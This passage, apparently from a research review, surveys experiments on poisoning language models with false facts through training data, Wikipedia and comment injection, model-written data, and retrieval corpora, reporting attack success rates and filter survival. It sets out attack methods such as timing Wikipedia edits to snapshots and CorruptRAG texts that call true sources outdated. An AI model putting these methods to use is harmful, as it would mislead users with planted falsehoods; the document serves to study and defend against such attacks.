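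The poisoned models trained on false statements about a set of target countries, and the matched controls trained on true statements in the same positions. In the runs with the smallest models, the training data for both versions included the same 465 true statements about each target country. It also included 1,000 statements about each country that were false for the poisoned model and true for the control. These made up 68% of the statements about that country (the topic share). The game did not appear in either version's training data.

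The direct questions tested whether a model gave the planted capital a higher probability than the true one after a phrase such as "The capital of France is". Across the eight models, the planted capital was more probable in 95.8–100% of these comparisons. But in the game, poisoned models led to the planted card only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than their controls. The table shows results for five of the eight models.

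| Model | Planted capital on direct questions | Planted card in the game (control → poisoned) | Correct card in the game (control → poisoned) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100% | 6.9% → 21.3% | 56.5% → 34.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% | 1.1% → 2.8% | 95.8% → 88.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6% | 3.1% → 13.4% | 88.1% → 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 0.3% → 2.7% | 99.4% → 96.1% |
| Kimi-Linear-48B | 95.8% | 2.6% → 6.4% | 84.2% → 78.9% |

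The game's tolerance for errors explains only part of this gap. The smallest model chose the planted capital 94.5% of the time when asked to pick directly from all eight cities. On a single yes-or-no question that separated the two capitals, it favoured the planted side on only 42.4% of boards, against 27–29% for clean models, so most of the effect had disappeared before the program combined any answers. Poor play by small models does not fully explain the gap either. The Qwen3.5-9B control found the right card almost every time, and its poisoned counterpart did so 96% of the time while preferring the wrong capital on nearly every direct question.

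A more likely explanation is that the models had learned to complete a sentence. The false statements in the small-model runs followed only five sentence patterns, which closely resembled the direct questions. Slocum and colleagues changed how diverse the false documents were while keeping their number fixed. Greater diversity made little difference to direct answers, but it led the models to use the false fact much more widely. A campaign of varied articles might therefore influence decisions more than Tian and Rizoiu's short statements did.

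Counting only how often a model's answers lead to the planted card also understates the harm. Gemma's accuracy fell by 26.4 points, but its answers led to the planted card only 10.3 points more often. If some answers fit Paris, the correct city, and others fit Berlin, the planted one, the closest match may be Rome, and a count of Berlin matches would miss that error.

A model can also pass the direct question and still make worse decisions. With 500 false statements per country instead of 1,000, the smallest model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. Those 15 cases (45%) accounted for 26 of the 63 boards (41%) where the model switched from the right card to the planted one. Passing the direct question offered hardly any protection because the model passed so narrowly. In the cases that passed, the true capital had gone from about a hundred million times as probable as the planted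 one, per token, to only about 1.2 times as probable. In the cases that failed, the probabilities had moved almost as far, and the planted capital ended up slightly more probable. With only 33 cases the comparison is imprecise, but a pass can clearly conceal a very large change.

### Correcting the fact

In the retraining experiment, the researchers first replaced every true statement about the target countries with a false one, effectively swapping the countries' capitals. They then gave the poisoned models 2,048 rounds of training on the correct statements. Afterwards the models preferred the true capital in 96.4–100% of direct comparisons, but in the game they reached the right card only 10.8% of the time, slightly worse than picking at random. Clean models given the same extra training reached it 88.4% of the time.

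The correction seems to have destroyed the models' ability to answer this kind of question about those countries, but only in models that had previously been poisoned. Before the correction, the same poisoned models had led to the right card on 81–94% of boards. The errors after it don't fit the explanation that the false capital survived and kept influencing decisions. Only 25 of 825 boards ended on the planted card. The models answered "true" about half the time whether or not that was correct, and they did badly even on questions where Paris and Berlin appeared together, which a false belief about the capital cannot affect.

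The result also depends on removing the true statements, which an outside attacker who publishes web pages cannot do. When Tian and Rizoiu added false statements and left the true ones in place, correction restored the facts and game accuracy fell only from 88.8% to 82.7%. Both results come from a single 1.5-billion-parameter model with three runs each. In the other combinations of models and facts, some clean controls also failed the game, so the researchers could not attribute the failures to poisoning. A developer who corrects a planted claim should test more than the direct question, but there is little evidence yet that corrections usually fail to repair a model's decisions.

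### A bushfire story that outlives its number

A false claim that people actually spread is more complicated than a wrong capital city. During the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, police in New South Wales reported that 183 people had faced legal action, including 24 charged with deliberately lighting fires. Facebook posts misreported this as more than 180 arrests for arson.

Tian and Rizoiu trained three versions of a small model, which has 1.5 billion parameters according to the paper's appendices. One version was trained on the misleading posts, one on corrected versions of them, and one on neutral text in their place. The misleading passages made up 1.76% of the training tokens, a much smaller share than the false statements in the capital game but far larger than the shares in the from-scratch experiments. The researchers trained each version three times and gave every resulting model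 12 prompts, such as requests for a summary or a public briefing.

In 15 of 36 answers, models trained on the misleading posts claimed that people had been arrested for arson. The figure was 1 of 36 after neutral training and 3 of 36 after corrected training. Ten of the 12 prompts didn't mention arson, and those ten produced 13 of the 15 false claims. Requests for briefings were the most affected, with seven false claims in nine answers. The number of false claims varied a lot between training runs, from two to eight in 12 answers, but it was always higher than in either control.

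Only seven of the 15 false answers gave the planted number, 183. Others gave 13, 18 or 133, including one briefing that reported 13 arrests for arson. A search for 183 would have missed more than half of the false answers.

To find out which part of the posts was responsible, the researchers wrote new passages that paired each number (24 or 183) with each description (arrests for arson or charges over alleged deliberate fires). They collected 12 answers for each of the four combinations.

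| Training passages | Answers claiming arson arrests | Answers giving 183 |
|---|---|---|
| 24 people, charges | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| 24 people, arson arrests | 7 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| 183 people, charges | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 183 people, arson arrests | 8 of 12 | 5 of 12 |

The models learned the number and the story separately. Passages that gave the correct number but described the charges as arrests taught the false story almost as well as passages that got both wrong. Misleading text can therefore teach a false story without containing a wrong figure that a fact-checker could look up. The samples are small and concern one news event, but the arrest wording produced the false story in all three training runs.

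The models also gave the exact false number less often as training went on, but errors based on it did not decline. The researchers asked how many people had been charged over deliberately lit fires, and checked whether each reply was above 50 and above 100. The true figure, 24, is below both. Between an early and a late stage of training, replies of 183 fell from 22 of 48 to 3 of 48, but wrong results on the two checks rose from 78 to 86 of 96. Many of the models had switched from 183 to 133. The posts caused only some of these errors, because models trained on neutral text also got 68 of 96 wrong. Corrected training reduced wrong results to 48 of 96, but no model gave 24 at the end.

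When the researchers stated the difference between the police's legal categories in the prompt, models trained on the false posts no longer claimed arson arrests in any of 12 answers, though three answers still gave a wrong number. This kind of correction works only if the user or a search system supplies the right information, and someone asking for a briefing usually doesn't have it.

### When a planted fact holds up

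Tian and Rizoiu's models often failed to carry a planted fact into a new task. Slocum and colleagues set out to plant facts that models would use in new tasks. They study false facts as a tool for safety research, for instance to see how a model behaves when it has been misinformed about its situation. For each fact, they generated 40,000 documents consistent with a detailed account of a world in which it was true. They mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter chatbot from Meta, on the mixture.

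One planted false claim was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. Besides asking about the temperature directly, the researchers had the model write software for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial kitchens and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, all of which depend on how hot the ovens run. To test whether the model would keep the claim when challenged, they told it that someone had trained it on something false and that it should rely on common sense, asked it to find the errors in a text that repeated the claim, and had a second model argue against the claim for four turns.

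The results depended heavily on how plausible the fact was. The team used 24 false facts in four classes:

| Class | Example | How well the planted fact held |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Well, though the untrained model often leaned the same way |
| Event before it ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | Well in most tests |
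| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Well in most tests |
| Contradiction of basic knowledge | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Less used in practical tasks, and fragile under challenge |

Models that had learned one of the more plausible false facts often defended it in the debate, citing supporting details from the invented documents. Extra reasoning time did not help them reject the false facts. A reasoning model tested separately changed sides partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. Larger models held the false facts at least as firmly as smaller ones.

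Slocum and colleagues could partly predict how successfully a false fact would be implanted from the probability the model assigned to it before training on the false documents. This probability explained about 60% of the variation between facts on most tests. On that basis, a claim that velmoss is safe should be easier to implant than a claim that gravity works differently, because little of what a model has learned contradicts the claim about velmoss.

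*Layer of Truth* seems to conflict with this, since common and concrete facts shifted more than specialised ones in that study. The disagreement may come from the measurements. *Layer of Truth* compares the probabilities of two short answers, while the inverse cube law failed mostly when a task or a challenge brought in other physics. The results also differ across languages. Slocum's models were trained on English documents but gave the planted answers just as readily in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean. When Churina's team questioned its poisoned models in Russian, their replies more often became unclear than false. Slocum's models were larger and trained on richer documents, and either difference could explain the contrast.

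The researchers put a notice at the top of each document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. The notice weakened the model's belief in the least plausible claims but had little or no effect on the others, even though the model could recognise the documents as false when asked. It also made no difference whether the claims were attributed to respected institutions, invented ones or nobody. Developers therefore can't assume that a model will discount a dubious page during training just because it can identify the page as dubious afterwards.

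The model usually began to adopt the false facts after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens about a single fact, with no accurate documents to counter them beyond what it had read in its original pretraining. That is at least 50 times the amount per fact that produced the first visible shift in *Layer of Truth*. The models, training settings and tests were all different, so a developer cannot use either figure to estimate how many velmoss articles would be dangerous.

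Slocum and colleagues also put the false fact in the model's instructions instead of training on it. The model used the fact in its work but often abandoned it when challenged. Sutradhar and Roger later trained a model to treat any fact in a marked part of its prompt as true. In at least some tests, it applied such facts almost as widely as models trained on documents about them, but it gave way more easily when users pushed back. Models may therefore abandon false claims more readily when the claims come from a prompt than when they were learned in training, though a retrieved web page differs from an instruction.

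### What "the model believes it" can mean

Researchers mean different things when they say that a model believes a planted claim. In *Layer of Truth*, a belief is a preference between two answers. Sutradhar and Roger require the model to behave as if the claim were true and to present it as its own knowledge, so an answer that attributes the claim to the prompt counts as a failure. Their untrained model often went along with a false fact in the prompt, but it almost always named the prompt as its source. Users can question a claim much more easily when the model names its source.

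Even a model's direct answer depends on how the question is asked. Tian and Rizoiu planted 12 false capitals in a Llama model and asked it to name each city. It gave the planted capital for six countries, or for only one if they counted only replies that were just a city name. When they asked for a factual sentence instead, it gave the planted capital for 11. A Qwen model did the reverse, giving 11 false capitals when asked for the city but 12 true sentences when asked for a sentence. The answer a model rates as more probable also doesn't reliably predict what it writes. In one test, 10 of the Llama model's 17 false statements were on questions where it had rated the true capital as more probable, so a test that only compares probabilities, as Zhang's did, can miss falsehoods that users would see.

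A planted fact can affect a model's answer to a related question if the model states the fact first, but not otherwise. One poisoned model had learned that Berlin was the capital of Chile. When Tian and Rizoiu asked only for the currency of Chile's capital, it correctly answered the Chilean peso. When they told it to name the capital first, it answered Berlin and the euro. Across 231 questions of this kind put to three poisoned models, the models gave the planted city's currency or continent 63 times when they named the capital first, and once when they gave only the final answer. The models may not have used the capital at all when giving only the final answer, since a model can learn Chile's currency without knowing its capital. Still, asking a poisoned model to reason step by step may sometimes lead it to use a falsehood that would not otherwise have affected its answer.

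A model can also use a claim in one setting and reject it in another. Slocum's gravity model applied the inverse cube law when solving physics problems, but correctly identified the law as false when asked to criticise a text. Neither response is obviously the model's real belief, and the question rarely matters in practice. If a model warns against velmoss when a patient asks about it, but omits the warning when drafting a list of medicines for a doctor, the patient who receives that list is still at risk.

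## Whether planted text survives crawling and filtering

The experiments above started with the false text already in the training data, but an outsider such as the velmoss seller would first have to get it there. Researchers have estimated the chances of doing this through Wikipedia edits and through comments on ordinary web pages.

### Wikipedia snapshots

Anyone can edit Wikipedia, but volunteers undo most vandalism quickly. Developers train on snapshots, which are copies of the whole encyclopedia that Wikipedia publishes at regular intervals. If a false edit is online when Wikipedia copies the article, it stays in that snapshot even if an editor reverts it a minute later.

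Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that Wikipedia copied its articles into snapshots in a predictable order, so an attacker could estimate when an article would be copied. From this timing and 18 months of edit records, they estimated that an attacker could have altered 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles in time for a snapshot.

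The 6.5% is the average chance that one well-timed edit to one article succeeds. Carlini and colleagues expect limits on editing speed and bans on suspicious addresses to keep a single attacker well below 6.5% of the encyclopedia at once. The estimate is otherwise cautious, since it is based on pessimistic assumptions about timing and allows only one attempt per article. The researchers made no edits themselves.

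Of the 35 other Wikipedias the team analysed, 22 appeared easier to poison than the English one, mainly because smaller Wikipedias take less time to copy, which makes the timing easier to predict. The estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Multilingual training sets also tend to rely more heavily on Wikipedia.

Wikipedia could largely close this gap by copying articles in random order, or by holding each snapshot for a day and applying the corrections editors make during that time. On English Wikipedia, about half of reversions come within five minutes and 90% within a day. The team told Wikimedia, which runs the site, about the problem before publishing, so the 6.5% figure, which is based on the 2022 process, may no longer hold.

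Wikipedia is also a small part of a modern corpus, supplying only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. Nearly all of Dolma 3's documents come from Common Crawl. The open web has no editors who review changes and no trusted version to compare a page with. Carlini and colleagues suggest that developers could accept material only if many different websites carry it, which would force an attacker to plant more copies. That might protect answers about aspirin, but the velmoss seller's own articles could easily be the ones that many websites carry.

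### Comments on other people's pages

Graf and colleagues examined public discussion areas, such as the comment section under a blog post, where an attacker can add text to a page that someone else owns. Their method, HALFLIFE, estimates the chance that such text ends up in a training corpus by multiplying three probabilities:

*P*(included) = *P*(injectable) × *P*(captured | injectable) × *P*(not filtered | captured, injectable).

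A page is injectable if an attacker can place text on it. The text is captured if it remains after software reduces the saved page to plain text. The last term is the chance that the page then passes the developer's filters.

| Step | What the researchers did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Injectable | Searched 181,857 pages from a late-2025 Common Crawl release for signs of comment software | 3.4% |
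| Captured | Replaced real comments in saved pages with planted ones and ran the text extraction used for Dolma 3 | 71.9% |
| Not filtered | Ran Dolma 3's filters on the resulting text | 5.5% |
| Included | Multiplied the three | 0.13% |

The paper's introduction gives the final figure as 0.15%, but the three steps multiply to 0.13%. Graf and colleagues note that this is about twice Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3. But reaching that many documents would require commenting on every page in the archive that has a comment section.

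For a smaller campaign, 0.13% makes the attack look harder than it is, because it includes the 96.6% of pages with no comments, which an attacker would skip. Once a comment is on a page, its chance of inclusion is 71.9% × 5.5%, or about one in 25. Getting 250 documents included would take attempts on roughly 190,000 random pages but only about 6,300 comments. That many documents was enough for a gibberish trigger but may not be enough for a false fact.

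Other assumptions make the attack look easier than it is. The 3.4% covers every page with signs of comment software, even if strangers can't post there. In a separate count of comment platforms, only about 23% of such pages allowed posting without an account. Counting only those pages would reduce the 0.13% to about 0.03%, though creating an account is easy on many sites.

The planted comments also replaced comments that had already passed moderation and spam filters, on pages that Common Crawl had already saved. A new comment might never appear, or appear only after the crawler's last visit. To avoid harming real sites, the researchers tested posting only on local copies of WordPress, the software behind 85% of the pages with comments, with settings that allow anonymous comments. The one-in-25 figure is therefore closer to an upper limit for this pipeline than to a forecast.

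HALFLIFE can also rule out ways of planting text, such as buying adverts on other people's pages. Graf and colleagues found no text adverts among more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl. Most slots were empty, because a browser fills them only when it runs the page's code, and Common Crawl saves pages without running it. When the team loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser, most adverts appeared in separate frames that text extraction doesn't read, and none of the remaining text came from an advertiser.

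### What the filters remove

The 5.5% in the last step is the share of pages that passed all three sets of filters. Of the pages that reached each set, 28.8% passed the general rules on length, symbols, repetition and blocked web addresses, 40.4% passed the English-language check and 47.1% passed the quality classifier. Most of the rejections were due to the rest of the page, not the planted comment. When the researchers left the original comments in place, 7.2% of the pages passed, which they don't consider a significant difference. They also had GPT-4.1 revise the planted comments over several rounds using feedback from the filters, but survival did not improve significantly.

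Filters can therefore remove most planted text without changing the topic share much. Suppose 200 false and 200 honest comments about velmoss enter the filters, and 5.5% of the false ones and 7.2% of the honest ones survive. About 11 false and 14 honest comments remain, so the topic share falls only from 50% to 43%. It would fall further if the honest warnings were on medical sites, whose pages pass the filters more often, and it could rise if the seller's pages were more polished than the pharmacists'.

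Each type of filter looks for a different fault, and a fluent false article has none of them.

*Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) lists a widely used set of length and symbol rules, which remove pages with fewer than 50 or more than 100,000 words, pages whose words average fewer than three or more than ten characters, and pages with too many symbols. These rules catch menus, tables and garbled text. The 50-word minimum applies to the whole page, so the planted comments can pass it even though they averaged only 37.5 words.

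Dolma 3's English filter keeps a page if a classifier puts the probability that it is English above 65% and the page contains at least two very common English words. The filter doesn't check accuracy, so a false article written in English passes.

Deduplication could stop a seller who posts one article on 200 sites. It made no difference to the planted comments, probably because the software compared whole pages and each comment was on a different page. Comparing paragraphs instead might catch a repeated comment, but a seller with a language model can cheaply produce 200 different versions.

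Quality classifiers score a page by how closely it resembles text the developer considers good. They work well against artificial text. *Winter Soldier* (2025) used an optimisation program to generate poisoned text, and a standard classifier rated all of it low quality. But fluent text can pass even when it is false. One of the planted comments claimed that gravity does not exist in Australia, and its page scored almost 300 times the passing threshold.

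Classifiers also differ in which text they rate highly. *Gaperon* (2025) hid 35 benchmark test documents in a larger collection and ranked the whole collection with four classifiers. The classifiers that help models learn most from a given amount of data tended to rank the test documents higher. A classifier trained to favour textbook-like prose might likewise rank a false article written like a textbook above a pharmacist's blunt warning, although *Gaperon* did not test false claims.

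Zhang and colleagues' *Anti-AI in the Wild* tested output from tools that website owners already use against AI crawlers. One tool serves computer code with deliberate mistakes. The researchers found faults in 66.5% of its samples, yet 93.6% passed a public filtering pipeline, compared with 95.0% of real code. Another kind of tool traps crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages. Only 16.4% of the text from these pages passed, but a trivial change in punctuation raised the figure to 91.9%.

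Zhang and colleagues found 564 documents from such tools in Common Crawl and one page of maze text in FineWeb, a public training dataset. The FineWeb page shows that this kind of text can survive crawling and filtering, but one page isn't enough to estimate how often it does, and maze text isn't written to teach a model any particular claim.

Dolma 3's general rules block certain web addresses but otherwise don't filter pages by publisher. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) searched FineWeb's data for state media and found that they supplied up to 17.8% of all web text in Uyghur. State media articles are not necessarily false, but one type of publisher can supply a large part of the text a model learns from in a language with little text online.

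### Rewriting, and a possible cost of blending in

Besides filtering, some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues tested this by asking GPT-4o-mini for a Wikipedia-like style. Rewriting almost eliminated artificial attacks, with random characters surviving in 1.2% of documents, but claims that one brand was better than another survived in 65.3%. Paraphrasing is supposed to preserve meaning, so it will usually preserve false claims too, and it may make clumsy ones read more like an encyclopedia.

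However, the effect of naturally worded planted text may be less likely to survive post-training. Graf and colleagues trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on data containing planted brand comparisons, at a poisoning rate of 0.1%. Comparisons written without question-and-answer labels moved the largest model's preferences 18 percentage points towards the planted brand before post-training, but this effect disappeared afterwards. Labelled versions kept an effect of two to three points, but labels make planted text easier to filter out.

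The largest model also lost more of the effect in post-training than the smallest did. This fits poorly with *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, which found that false comparisons lasted through post-training in models of up to 7 billion parameters. The newer experiment covered only three pairs of brands, so it doesn't establish whether larger models generally lose planted preferences.

### Claims in model-written training data

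Developers also train models on synthetic data, such as answers written by other models. If one model has learned the claim that velmoss is safe, a model trained on its answers could learn it too, without anyone planting it again.

Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on data with a poisoning rate of 2%, then asked it ordinary questions from public training sets. They measured the infection rate, which is the share of its answers that contained the planted content. They also designed a modified attack that makes a model bring up the planted content in answers to unrelated questions.

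| Planted content | Infection rate, ordinary poisoning | Infection rate, modified attack (highest) |
|---|---|---|
| A hostile opinion of a politician | 0–0.20% | 85.6% |
| A false value for the mathematical constant *e* | 0.22–1.10% | 62.4% |
| Praise for one technology company | 0.02–0.06% | 87.8% |

The paper says that ordinary poisoning stays below 0.1%, which its own results contradict. The rates are low either way, mainly because few people ask about the targeted subject. At most 0.24% of the questions in the datasets the team examined concerned one of the planted topics. A model that is completely wrong about velmoss can still write clean answers about other subjects. When Liang and colleagues trained five models in succession, each on the previous one's answers, ordinary poisoning lost much of its effect after the first model.

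That protection depends on which questions the developer asks. A developer generating training data about every known drug interaction would ask about velmoss, and the false answer would go into the next model's training set. The experiment used general-purpose and reasoning questions, so it provides little evidence about specialised medical data.

The modified attack did not weaken over the five models, but it is a poor guide to what the velmoss seller could do. It alters the question-and-answer pairs used for fine-tuning, which someone who publishes web pages doesn't control, and its poisoning rate is 20 times that of the brand experiment. It would also be easy to notice, because the model gives a wrong value for *e* in more than half of its answers to unrelated questions. Versions with smoother wording were harder to detect but spread less, with an infection rate of 14.5% for the false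 constant.

### No estimate for current commercial models

The leading AI companies do not publish their current training corpora or filters, so no outside estimate covers a frontier model of 2026. HALFLIFE's figures come from one open pipeline, and Graf and colleagues warn that the crawlers at major laboratories may differ in what they visit, how often they visit it, and what they discard.

The true figure could be lower if a company strips out comments, gives less weight to pages with open posting forms, or compares old and new copies of a page to find recent additions. Graf and colleagues recommend all three, but outsiders can't tell which laboratories already do them. The figure could be higher if a company crawls more often than Common Crawl does and so saves some comments before moderators delete them.

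Even for open pipelines, the estimates leave out the velmoss seller's simplest option, publishing articles on its own websites. The seller needs no one's permission to post there and controls the whole page, so the 5.5% pass rate for comment pages doesn't apply. A clean 500-word article in English would probably pass much more often, provided a crawler visits the site.

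## Experiments with false documents in a retrieval corpus

If the velmoss seller's article never reaches a training set, it can still influence answers through retrieval. Two conditions apply: the system has to fetch the article, and the model has to adopt its claim. Leaving aside cases where a model arrives at the false answer by itself,

*P*(success) = *P*(retrieved) × *P*(adopted | retrieved).

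Most papers report only an overall attack success rate, which is the share of targeted questions on which the system gives the attacker's chosen answer. In laboratory experiments, this rate ranges from 0% to 100%. Much of the variation comes from how many true passages compete with the planted ones, which model the system uses, and how the researchers count successes.

### Five texts among 2.7 million

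Zou, Geng and colleagues ran the experiment that most later work builds on, published as *PoisonedRAG* (2025). They used Natural Questions, a dataset that combines real Google searches with a corpus of Wikipedia passages. Without access to the retriever's internals, they added five false texts for each targeted question to 2,681,468 clean ones. Their main result, from an earlier version of the paper (2024), was that the system gave the planted answer to 97% of the targeted questions. Five older attacks stayed below 70%.

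Five texts are about 0.0002% of that corpus, but a typical system in these experiments retrieves only five passages for the model, so all of them can be planted.

*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) repeated the attack as part of a comparison of 13 attacks and seven defences. Google had withdrawn PaLM 2, the model in the original experiment, so the main tests used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. The model gave the planted answer to 62% of questions, compared with 97% in the original experiment. The benchmark's retrieval scores imply that planted texts made up about 96% of the fetched passages. GPT-4o-mini still answered 27% of the questions correctly, presumably mostly from what it had learned in training. The 62% therefore measures how often a model gives the planted answer instead of relying on its training when almost every retrieved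 document is false, which is a harsher test than a model would face with most planted claims.

### One text per question

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, limited every attack to a single text per question, because outnumbering the true passages takes effort and five similar texts are easier to notice than one. Their own attack, CorruptRAG, uses a text that mentions the true answer and describes it as outdated. The AS version has fixed wording, and in the AK version a language model rewrites the text into smoother prose. The table gives their results on Natural Questions, with ranges across four OpenAI models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o.

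| Attack, one text per question | Planted text retrieved | Planted answer given |
|---|---|---|
| Text optimised only to be retrieved | 100% | 2–6% |
| PoisonedRAG, cut to one text | 99% | 52–69% |
| CorruptRAG-AS | 98% | 89–97% |
| CorruptRAG-AK | 98% | 85–95% |

All four attacks almost always met the first condition, so nearly all the difference between them comes from the second. The text in the top row matched the question well enough for the retriever to return it but gave the model no usable claim.

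CorruptRAG misled models with a false statement and a claim that other sources were out of date, rather than with instructions. When the researchers told GPT-4-turbo to ignore any instructions in what followed, the success rate of a prompt injection attack dropped from 78% to 63%, but the two CorruptRAG versions stayed at 92–94%. GPT-4o-mini answered that Brazil hosted and won the first football World Cup, although the correct answer, Uruguay, must have appeared many times in its training data. This weakness will be hard to remove entirely, because a model that always favored its training data over newer documents would gain little from retrieval.

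Later single-text attacks make the supposed update more elaborate. AuthChain, introduced by Chang, Li and colleagues (2025) in *One Shot Dominance*, combines an invented chain of evidence with an appeal to authority. *ToxicRAG* invents events that overturned the old answer and a list of institutions that accept the new one. It compares all these attacks on four open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, using 100 questions each from the datasets Natural Questions, HotpotQA (whose questions require facts from more than one article) and MS-MARCO (Bing searches and web passages).

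| Attack, one text per question | Planted answer given, all models and datasets |
|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 22–46% |
| CorruptRAG-AS | 28–58% |
| CorruptRAG-AK | 55–77% |
| AuthChain | 53–83% |
| ToxicRAG | 61–91% |

The ranking of the attacks is probably more reliable than their success rates. CorruptRAG scored 84–98% in its developers' own tests on the same three datasets, with different models and a different retriever. *ToxicRAG* also reports a second set of runs that includes its default model, retriever and settings. With that setup, the attack succeeded 71% of the time on Natural Questions, compared with 88% in the main results, though the runs may have drawn different questions. This 17-point difference is larger than ToxicRAG's largest lead over its strongest rival, which was 11 points.

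On MS-MARCO, the system retrieved a planted ToxicRAG document for only 66% of questions but gave the planted answer to 61–63%, so the model seems to have repeated the planted answer nearly every time it received such a document. With PoisonedRAG, the system retrieved a planted document for 88% of questions but gave the planted answer to only 34–43%. An operator who measured only how often planted documents were retrieved would wrongly rank PoisonedRAG as the more effective attack.

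### When true passages compete

In the original Natural Questions corpus, few passages contain the answer to any one question. A check of the five passages that the benchmark's system fetched without an attack found that, for most questions, only one had the correct answer. The benchmark also includes a medium and a large version of each dataset, made by adding more passages with correct answers. The table shows the results for GPT-4o-mini. The planted shares are inferred from the retrieval scores, which also imply that five CorruptRAG texts were planted per question, not one.

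| Natural Questions corpus | PoisonedRAG: planted share of fetched passages | Planted answer | Right answer | CorruptRAG-AK: planted share of fetched passages | Planted answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 96% | 62% | 27% | 95% | 88% | 4% |
| Medium expansion | 48% | 11% | 65% | 40% | 50% | 36% |
| Large expansion | 19% | 3% | 89% | 17% | 20% | 74% |

The other four datasets follow the same pattern. PoisonedRAG succeeded on 65–91% of questions in the original versions and 4–11% in the large expansions.

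True passages protect the model by taking places in the fetched set that planted texts would otherwise fill, and by giving it something to weigh against the planted texts that remain. The second effect clearly occurred with PoisonedRAG. If planted texts made up 48% of all fetched passages, they must have reached the model on at least 48% of questions, but it adopted their answer on only 11%.

CorruptRAG resists this second kind of protection much better because it gives the model a reason to discount the true passages. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues added five true passages per question, planted one false text and had the system fetch ten passages. PoisonedRAG's success rate fell to 1–17%, depending on the dataset, while CorruptRAG's was still 72–81%. The benchmark reported only 20% for five CorruptRAG texts, but its system fetched just five passages and had many more true ones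 to choose from. On average, fewer than one of the five fetched was planted. Most of CorruptRAG's decline there may therefore have come from true passages crowding it out of the results, not from the model recognising a falsehood.

Fetching more passages, a common suggestion for reducing the influence of planted ones, protects a model only if the corpus contains more true text relevant to the question. On the original Natural Questions corpus, it did not help against most attacks because the extra passages were mostly irrelevant. CorruptRAG's success also hardly changed as the number of fetched passages rose from five to 30.

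The expanded corpora are probably more realistic for a question about aspirin. The original corpora are closer to reality for a data void such as velmoss, though the real situation may be worse.

### How much the model matters

Most of the results so far come from GPT-4o-mini or small open models. *Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) tested six models against five attacks while developing a method for tracing planted text. It sorted replies by whether the model gave a planted answer, declined to answer, or gave some other answer. The results below are for the version of PoisonedRAG that needs no access to the retriever.

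| Model | Natural Questions: planted answer | No answer | Other answer | MS-MARCO: planted answer | No answer | Other answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 95% | 0% | 5% | 66% | 1% | 33% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 92% | 0% | 8% | 57% | 1% | 42% |
| Llama 3 8B | 92% | 0% | 8% | 65% | 2% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 80% | 14% | 6% | 57% | 9% | 34% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | 49% | 4% | 32% | 28% | 40% |
| GPT-5-mini | 6% | 93% | 0.4% | 10% | 88% | 2% |

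The rate of planted answers usually depended more on the model than on the attack. Across all five attacks, the two Gemma models (open models from Google) gave planted answers to 82–95% of the Natural Questions set. GPT-5-mini did so on 3–10% of questions in either dataset and declined to answer 88–97% of the time. Qwen2.5 was the main exception, as its rate on Natural Questions varied from 40% to 86% depending on the attack.

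GPT-5-mini hardly ever repeated the planted falsehood, but it hardly ever answered correctly either. A correct reply is neither the planted answer nor a refusal, so it falls under "other answer", a category that never exceeded 2% for this model. The model may have refused because the documents contradicted what it had learned in training, or it may refuse most questions in this set-up whatever the documents contain. Distinguishing these explanations requires its refusal rate with clean documents, but this comparison covers only poisoned ones.

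The benchmark tested ten models, including versions of Claude, Gemini and GPT-4.1. All were substantially vulnerable on the original Natural Questions corpus, but Claude was much more resistant than the others, especially to attacks that plant a specific answer. This difference suggests that developers can train a model to treat retrieved text more critically, though the comparison does not show what Anthropic did differently. GPT-5-mini is more than a year old and far from the strongest model available, so its result and Claude's are weak evidence of how the leading models of late 2026 would do.

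Results vary a great deal with the set-up, even for one model. Three of these papers tested PoisonedRAG on GPT-4o-mini with Natural Questions. The model gave the planted answer 69% of the time in the CorruptRAG paper, 62% in the benchmark and 48% in *Needle-in-RAG*. The CorruptRAG paper reported the highest figure even though it planted only one text per question, while the benchmark planted five. Refusals varied even more. The model declined 49% of questions in *Needle-in-RAG* but at most about 11% in the benchmark, where planted and correct answers together made up 89%. The papers used different questions, and a small change in the instructions, such as whether the model may reply that it doesn't know, could shift many answers from one category to another.

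### What counts as a success

The simplest way to score an attack is to search the reply for the exact text of the planted answer. This misses replies that express the planted answer in other words. It can also count a failure as a success. For example, if the planted answer is "no", the reply "I do not know" counts as a match because "not" and "know" both contain "no".

Zhang and colleagues compared three ways of judging the replies: string matching, a language model, and their own reading. Their figures are for GPT-4o-mini on MS-MARCO, with one text per question.

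| Attack | String match | Model as judge | Human reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 58% | 69% | 73% |
| CorruptRAG-AS | 89% | 92% | 92% |
| CorruptRAG-AK | 93% | 96% | 96% |

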